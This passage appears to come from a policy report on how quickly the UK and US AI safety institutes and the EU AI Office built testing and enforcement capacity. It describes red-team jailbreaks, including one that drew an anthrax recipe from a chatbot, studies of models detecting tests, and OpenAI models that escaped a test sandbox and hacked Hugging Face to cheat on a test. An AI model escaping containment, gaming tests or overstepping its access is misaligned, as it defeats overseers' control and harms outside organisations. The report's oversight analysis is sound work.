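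The Institute for Government comes closer to a comparison in its interviews about six British bodies, but its aim was to find out why they struggled. Academic studies tend to cover the period after an agency becomes active. *PCAOB Enforcements*, for instance, describes the disciplinary actions the audit board took through 2008 and examines what the punished firms had in common. Political scientists who study the creation of agencies have mostly asked who controls them and how long they last.

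The table falls well short of a proper measurement, which would list every regulator that a government created over some period and follow each from its founding date, including any that never used their powers. The table's eight regulators are heavily weighted towards finance and technology, and all of them still exist. The typical delay would look longer if the table included bodies that governments abolished before they could act, and probably shorter if it included routine mergers, which attract little attention.

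Eight cases can still disprove a general claim about how long new regulators take to act, since OSHA took compulsory action within five months of its founding law and California's agency needed four years. The cases are much weaker evidence about why some regulators were faster, because the advantages tend to come together. OSHA had ready-made rules, an existing bureau and an easy first case. No other regulator in the table had the same combination, so it is impossible to tell how much time each advantage saved.

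## How quickly did the AI safety institutes become able to test models?

The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States each published their first test of a leading model about a year after their governments announced the work. They test models with the developers' permission. When they started, they had staff but no law to enforce, as Ofcom and the Digital Markets Unit did for years, but neither government had introduced a bill to give its institute powers.

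### The British taskforce and institute

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article. In November 2023, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the taskforce's work.

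The UK's AI Safety Institute is part of the government's science department, so it did not have to wait for a statute or a board. It published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the government announced the taskforce that became the institute. The tests covered five unnamed models. Several could solve simple hacking exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Basic tricks got round the safeguards of all five. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise national security and crime.

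UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The latest figure, from its website some time after June 2026, is over 100 technical staff. It is hard to tell from these figures how fast the technical team is growing. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees, but it probably meant technical staff, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

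UK AISI says it has £66 million a year. It also has priority access to the government's most powerful computers. The institute has close links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The next month Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He was still interim director in May 2026.

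### What a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An institute tests such a model mainly to learn what it could help someone do if they meant harm, and whether the model's safeguards would stop that person.

A "red team" tests safeguards by playing the attacker. In one session in 2026, four experts at the British institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot. The institute passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

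Tests of dangerous abilities look more like exams. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They described their methods in a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earned credit for each stage it reached, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best at hacking among models that anyone can download. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

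The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack once, while the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

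Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers had also built in a route for the attacker to find. The testers therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in. They could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. As a result, they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on the browser flaws alone, and the estimate had a wide margin of error.

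The assessment also shows how much testing depends on developers' help. The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers presumably arranged special access.

### What the British institute has found since 2025

The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Because every model failed, the effort needed to break each one is more useful for comparing them. In spring 2026, the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

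The institute's best-known test was of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

The institute found that two Chinese models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A shorter gap leaves less time to fix software flaws before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines can also get around its safeguards.

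After finding that chatbots can shift political opinions, the institute also published a study in *Science* on how they persuade people. It is now studying whether models detect tests and change their behaviour in response, which would make some of its other results less reliable than they look.

### The American institute

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain's, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). About ten months later, in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to their new models before release. The institute published its first test about three months after that, in November 2024. It had worked with the British institute to test an Anthropic model before its release.

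In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. It kept testing models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It later also made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

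Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. According to IFP, an American think tank that wants the centre to have more money, it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan adds about $5 million a year, which brings the total to about $15 million.

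Comparisons with Britain vary because of the same loan. The British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million, almost six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million. IFP estimated in 2026 that the centre would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do everything the administration had asked. The White House requested $27 million for 2027.

There is no reliable public figure for the number of staff at the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article, reported that the British institute had more than three times as many people. If the British total was still about 250, the American centre had at most about 80. If the comparison covered only technical staff, the centre may have had about 30.

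### Did the government stop the centre publishing?

The White House weakened the centre's position in spring 2026. In April it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer linked his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

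On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that assigned an important part of the testing work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects critical infrastructure got 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The three agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

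Participation would still be voluntary. The order called for a framework under which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to Gizmodo's account of that report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI already did.

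A detailed report on which model hacks best is useful to criminals as well as defenders, which is an argument for secrecy. But members of both parties criticised the instruction. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

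The centre did keep publishing. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model from February. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. On 17 September the centre published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

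NIST lists the centre's other publications, including advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

The model assessments that NIST has listed since June are all of Chinese models, with American ones used only for comparison. The Associated Press's report on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is therefore too broad. The centre seems to have kept its findings on new American models private, which fits the reported instruction. The public may have lost less than the news reports suggest, because the DeepSeek reports that the centre published in September 2025 and May 2026 were also about Chinese models.

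The centre's reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in August that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI plan had asked for such research. The main findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't mention either subject.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as head of the centre, resigned in July, and Khanna (2026) noted that NIST's director had taken over temporarily. The director was still doing both jobs in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

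### The attempt to give it a statute

The centre has no founding law, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Congress. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither chamber had passed it by July.

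Obernolte himself called the money "insufficient". He proposed giving the centre $100 million a year and removing the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts it could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not require companies to submit their models. It calls for a study of whether the centre should have more authority, and some members of Congress have discussed creating a fuller regulator.

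### Japan, Australia and the international network

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up similar bodies. Japan put its institute inside a government agency that promotes information technology. On 30 October 2026, the institute published a test of GLM-5.3 which found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Australia opened its institute in 2026, after Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders.

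Many of the institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 under a different name. In December 2025 CAISI hosted members in San Diego, where they compared ways of running automated tests and reached a preliminary consensus on good practice. The network then published a list of recommended methods and unsolved problems.

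Shared methods matter most to the smaller institutes, which lack the resources to develop every test themselves. They would also make it easier to compare results from different countries. But the network has no power over developers, so it can't get a member access to a model that the developer wants to keep private.

### Testing by agreement

The institutes could start quickly because they didn't need to write codes of practice, as Ofcom did, or set up a procedure for companies to answer the evidence against them. An institute that tests by agreement can start when the developer provides access, and the developer has little reason to challenge the result in court because it has no legal consequences.

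Companies that agree to testing get free help from people who know how to attack their products, including some from the intelligence agencies. They may also hope that cooperation will make compulsory rules seem less necessary.

Developers can also choose who gets access and on what terms. The British institute could test Mythos almost at once, but the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks after the announcement, according to IFP. The British researchers also receive no information about how companies train their leading models, so they can't check whether a developer cut corners.

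An institute can run a model that anyone can download without asking for permission. This may partly explain why the American centre has published so much about Chinese models, many of which are downloadable. But an institute can't do much about a fault in such a model. The report on Kimi K3, published four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let people download the model, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Neither the British nor the American government could make Moonshot wait. A regulator with full powers in either country would probably have had the same trouble with a company based in China.

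### Is this real capacity?

The institutes can certainly test models fast enough to keep up with releases. These are the delays between a developer releasing or announcing a model and an institute publishing results:

| Model | Released or announced | Institute | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | April 2026 | British | April 2026 | 6 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | British and American | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
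| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | American | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | American | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Japanese | 30 October 2026 | 77 days |

These figures make the institutes look slightly faster than they are, because the short reports on Kimi K3 and Mythos came first and took priority over a fuller set of tests, at least in Kimi K3's case. Building a new test also takes much longer than running an old one. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, announced a partnership in February 2025 and produced their first benchmark 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it.

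Testing can also lead companies to change their products. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its models Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found. A regulator might have needed months of formal proceedings to get the same weaknesses fixed.

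The companies decide which weaknesses to fix, and an institute can't penalize them if they refuse. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell how often a developer has ignored a warning. The published examples come from the institute and from companies that chose to cooperate, and both have reason to present the arrangement as a success.

A testing body may have little influence over its own government's decisions. In 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model involved only days earlier. But Transformer reported that CAISI's findings had little effect, and that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

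Transformer also pointed out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable don't credit CAISI with finding any weaknesses. This is weaker evidence, since the centre may have reported its findings privately. The British institute has no more legal power than the American one, but it appears to have had much more influence on companies and its own government. Money, staff and steadier support from ministers probably explain some of the difference.

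Of the three parts of operational capacity, the institutes have staff, though the American one has few. They have no compulsory powers, and their standing depends on who is in office. They have learned to examine a frontier model in about the time most new regulators take to send their first formal demand, which is an achievement, but they can't investigate a company that refuses them access.

If a legislature later gave an AI safety institute regulatory powers, its staff would still be valuable. Like the Digital Markets Unit, the institute would have prepared before gaining them. Its staff would already know the models and the companies, but it would have to hire lawyers and investigators. Developers might also become more guarded once the people testing their models could fine them.

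## How long did the EU AI Office take to use its first legal power?

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 31 months after the European Commission decided to create it. The Office supervises general-purpose AI models and, unlike the AI safety institutes, can demand answers from a company under threat of a fine. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and first used it 22 days later.

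### Where the 31 months went

The AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the Commission, the EU's executive, so the Commission could set it up without waiting for a law. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates the founding decision to 24 January 2024, several months before the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force. The Office was due to begin work on 16 June, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

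The AI Act's timetable accounts for most of the delay. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about six months after the Commission's decision. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Office could not enforce them until a year after that. It could have made a formal demand only in the last 22 days of the delay.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

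### Demanding documents, evaluating models and ordering changes

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the three powers the Act gives the Office over these developers, from weakest to strongest.

The Office can first demand documents and information under Article 91, including technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model's risks. It needs this material to judge whether a developer is meeting its duties.

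If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. It can also do this after the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, formally warns of systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can require access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 lets the Office require a developer to obey the rules or reduce a particular risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. TikTok ended a dispute under the Digital Services Act in much the same way in 2024.

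The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a smaller maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. That seems to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to those failures too.

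### What the Office did without these powers

Before August 2026 the Office wrote guidance and talked to companies. Its largest project was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how developers can meet their duties. The Office ran the drafting, which involved companies, researchers and campaign groups. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not.

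The Commission also published guidelines to encourage companies to sign. It promised to place more trust in those that did, and warned the rest to expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. This warning had little force until the Office could send binding requests.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described supervision during this period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That work gave Mätzler a first-hand view of the supervision, though from the companies' side.

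The limits of cooperation became clear in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier contrasted this offer with the talks with Anthropic, according to KFGO. He called those talks "good exchanges" but could not say whether they would lead to access.

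Anthropic also turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that once the Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

Voluntary talks were slow, but by June Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The British AI Security Institute, which also has no compulsory powers, had published its findings on the model within six days of the announcement. The EU's weaker position in the spring was due partly to its lack of legal powers, but the British case suggests that technical reputation and existing relationships with the companies also mattered.

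### Staffing against the plans

In May 2024 the Commission said that the Office would employ more than 140 people. The Office appears to have taken about two years to reach that number. A year after its launch, it had "more than 100 experts", according to *The European AI Office*, a page on data.europa.eu.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The latest published total is from June 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office therefore probably missed its 2025 target, partly because qualified people were hard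 to recruit.

Many of these people do not supervise companies. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* described five units in 2024, several of which promote AI research and its use in fields such as weather forecasting and cancer diagnosis. The Office later added a sixth, for health and life sciences.

The Office's regulation and compliance unit and its AI safety unit do most of the enforcement. The safety unit checks how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks. Together the two units had 71 staff when the Office gained its powers, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). In June, Virkkunen had counted more than 40 people in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person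 team* (2026) gave a slightly lower number in late July, possibly because staff had left or were counted differently.

On 31 July 2026, the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. But Politis reported that the Commission was advertising jobs in the two enforcement units and expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case many of the new staff will arrive a year or so after the powers took effect.

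Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The two units would have about 110 people if the Commission filled all the new posts and nobody left. If only the safety unit is counted, the Office would need to quadruple its current staff. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has a reason to recommend a high number, but its figure is well below Ofcom's plan for 450 people to work on online safety in one country.

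The Office can also call on outside scientists. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel in June 2026, two months before enforcement began. At the end of July it named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on checking the safety of AI systems, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission had announced an adviser's post in May 2024. If nobody held it in the meantime, the Office had no lead scientific adviser for its whole preparatory period.

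### The first requests

The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Virkkunen told Euractiv about the requests that week but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

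Most of the requests seem to have been about copyright. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its earlier informal questions.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Its questions covered how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, including the security of their buildings and computers. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after its release.

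The Commission has not published how many companies received the safety questions. Virkkunen said that not every developer did, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some over the previous months. The Office knew from the voluntary period which companies had ignored it and which had already explained themselves, so its first requests were more selective.

A simple request is one of the mildest ways to use a compulsory power. Companies have a legal duty to supply the information, but if one doesn't answer, the Commission's next step is to send a second request, which it can enforce with a fine. The August requests still count as the Office's first compulsory act, but they took far less work than evaluating a model would have.

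### Questions about the escaped agents

The Office faced a more urgent matter before its powers began. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

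Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. At the end of July, an official said the Commission was in contact with the companies and would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the companies handed over documents voluntarily but the Office judged them insufficient. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the incidents. On the same day, Virkkunen held a special meeting with the Scientific Panel.

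The panel then helped write further questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices as a result. These appear to be the questions the Commission put to the companies in November, which Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) reported on the 10th. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

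The AI Office asked its formal questions about the incidents up to ten weeks after it gained its powers, which is slow compared with the fastest earlier cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered inspections at 23 reactors two days after a power company reported cracked pipes. The European Commission's Digital Services Act team questioned X within a week of the Hamas attacks on Israel. However, the companies were giving the AI Office documents during those weeks, and it may have lost some time by waiting to see whether these would be enough.

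Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

### Does the AI Act cover what happened?

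The Office may not have the legal power to punish either company for these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such cases, and lawyers argued that the exemption prevents the Office from acting on them.

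The Commission takes a broader view of the Act. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the companies' offence would be the poor assessment that allowed the escape, even though the escape happened in a test.

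The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. It is weaker for one already on the market, because the developer must keep assessing and reducing that model's risks. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the model escaped, the exemption for testing before release would be hard to apply.

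If the lawyers are right, the Office could not fine a company for losing control of an unreleased model, even with a much larger safety unit. Only a change in the law could fix that, as was true of the investigative powers that Britain's Food Crime Unit lacked. The gap would be serious because developers often test their most capable models internally for months before anyone else sees them.

### Was the wait for preparation, or did it hide a shortage?

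Supporters of the long wait can point to how the Office used its powers once it had them. Within about three weeks, it wrote to more than 30 companies with questions that followed from its earlier talks. Mätzler judged that the Office had "done its homework". The Commission also kept to the August date for general-purpose models while postponing other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems. It would probably have postponed the general-purpose date too if the Office had been completely unprepared.

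Critics think the Office is too small and too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews. The investigation found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's own party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

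The recent changes to the Act also made the Office responsible for supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It took on this work before the new posts in its enforcement units became available.

A lack of staff explains little of the 31-month delay. Even with 500 people in 2025, the Office would have had no legal power to send a binding request. Its small size also does not show that the last year of waiting was necessary. The developers' duties began in August 2025, when the Office had between 100 and 140 people, presumably enough to send formal letters to 30 companies. If the Act had given the Office its first power at the same time, it could have demanded documents about Mythos in April 2026 and formally questioned OpenAI in July.

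The extra year helped companies because the code of practice was new and they needed time to write their documentation and appoint representatives in the EU. It also gave the Office a better idea of whom to question. But the Act delayed the Office's easiest power, requesting information, for as long as its hardest ones. Lawmakers could have allowed these requests straight away and postponed only the fines for breaking the new duties.

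The shortage matters more for evaluating models, which takes skilled people and well-designed tests. The safety unit has around 40 staff, while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. In late November the Scientific Panel was still deciding what to work on first in areas such as evaluations and cyber risk. Its members are outside experts who can help the Office, but they are not a standing team of testers.

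*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups identified the same weakness. They noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. OpenAI and Anthropic may have answered the Office's questions accurately, but to find out whether a model can still escape, the Office would need to test the model or have someone it trusts test it.

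### The four dates

| | EU AI Office | Days after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 24 January 2024 | 0 |
| Opening date | 16 June 2024 | 144 |
| First compulsory act | 24 August 2026 (requests for information) | 943 |
| Planned staffing | More than 140 by June 2026, as planned in 2024; about 40 more enforcement posts expected in 2027 | At most about 880 for the original plan |

The Commission created the Office before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so counting from the founding date makes the Office look slower than regulators whose delays are counted from the signing of a law. Counting from August 2024, the Office took almost 25 months to use its first legal power. That is still longer than the median of about 17 months for the eight regulators from OSHA to the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, and about twice as long as the Digital Services Act team took to send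 its first request.

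## What makes hiring technical staff slow, and what has made it faster?

In the 2024 financial year, the average US federal hire took 101 days from the request to fill the job to the new employee's first day. The EU AI Office announced its lead scientific adviser about 19 months after applications closed. Government procedure accounts for most of the US delay but probably only part of the AI Office's. Few people can do the most specialised jobs, and many of them are ineligible, better paid elsewhere or unwilling to move.

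### Where the 101 days go

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency, wants to cut the average to 80 days, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* suggests how an agency could divide up the 80 days:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Confirm the need, request the hire and review the job description | 3 |
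| Decide which skills matter and how to test them | 5 |
| Write and post the advertisement | 2 |
| Receive applications | 10 |
| Rank applicants and send the manager a list | 16 |
| Interview and choose | 15 |
| Make a tentative offer | 3 |
| Start the background check | 10 |
| Make the official offer | 2 |
| Wait for the person to start | 14 |

US federal agencies took 55 days to get from a hiring request to an accepted offer and another 46 days to get the new hire to work, according to a chart by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a policy group. The first stage was roughly on schedule, but the second took 20 days longer than the maximum of 26 that the Office of Personnel Management allows.

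Some delays come before anyone asks to fill a job. Since October 2025, each US federal agency has needed a committee to approve every vacancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). For most of that year, a hiring freeze had stopped agencies from filling civilian jobs, except in fields such as national security. Late budgets can also delay hiring, because managers hesitate to hire when they have only temporary funding.

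The agency must then grade the job, which fixes its pay. The grade depends on a written description of the duties, and revising an outdated description can take weeks or months. An agency can reuse its analysis of a familiar job, but it needs a new analysis for a position unlike any it already has, and at a new regulator that could be nearly every position.

Job adverts can put off qualified applicants. Some agencies insist that adverts use the official job title and the wording of the internal job description, which outsiders may not recognise. Adverts for all but the lowest grades must also include four essay questions, including one about how the applicant would help advance the president's policies.

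Personnel staff usually rank the applicants before the manager sees them. The Federation of American Scientists found that in 90% of open competitions, these staff relied only on CVs and applicants' ratings of their own skills. About 12% of managers chose nobody from the list, and 39% of those managers said no candidate was good enough. Since May 2025, agencies have had to use at least one technical test or similar assessment. This should produce better lists, but agencies need someone with enough expertise to write and mark the test.

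The official averages are less exact than they look. They presumably leave out searches that ended without a hire, which are likely to be common for rare skills. Even GAO, which audits other agencies, had trouble measuring its own hiring. Its inspector general's *Time to Hire* (2026) found that GAO took about 103 days to fill key jobs, and that GAO's internal calculations had left out about 30% of those hires and used inaccurate dates for the start of the hiring process.

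### Security clearance

For jobs that involve classified information, clearance can take longer than all the other hiring steps combined. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 205 days and a first Secret clearance 92, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. The trade website ClearanceJobs gives 243 days for Top Secret under a newer method that counts every case, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision.

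Background investigations have become much quicker. For the highest-risk jobs, the time taken by the fastest 90% of investigations fell from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council credits reforms at the agency that does most of the investigations.

About 80% of new staff can start before the final decision on their background check, once they have passed quicker checks such as fingerprints. That figure is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting people early is risky, as the TSA's experience with unchecked screeners shows, but in this case the agency completes the most useful checks first. Starting early also helps less if the job is to test a model's hacking abilities with an intelligence agency, since the new employee may have to wait for access to secret material.

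### British and European hiring times

British departments took an average of 100 days to hire someone, according to the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023). That is almost the same as the American figure, but the British count starts later, at the job advertisement, so hiring in Britain was probably slower.

Later figures look much better. *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2024), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gave median hiring times of 25 to 69 days across the main departments that spring, and 20 to 70 days for senior officials. Departments may have improved, but these are medians, which a few very slow hires raise much less than they would an average.

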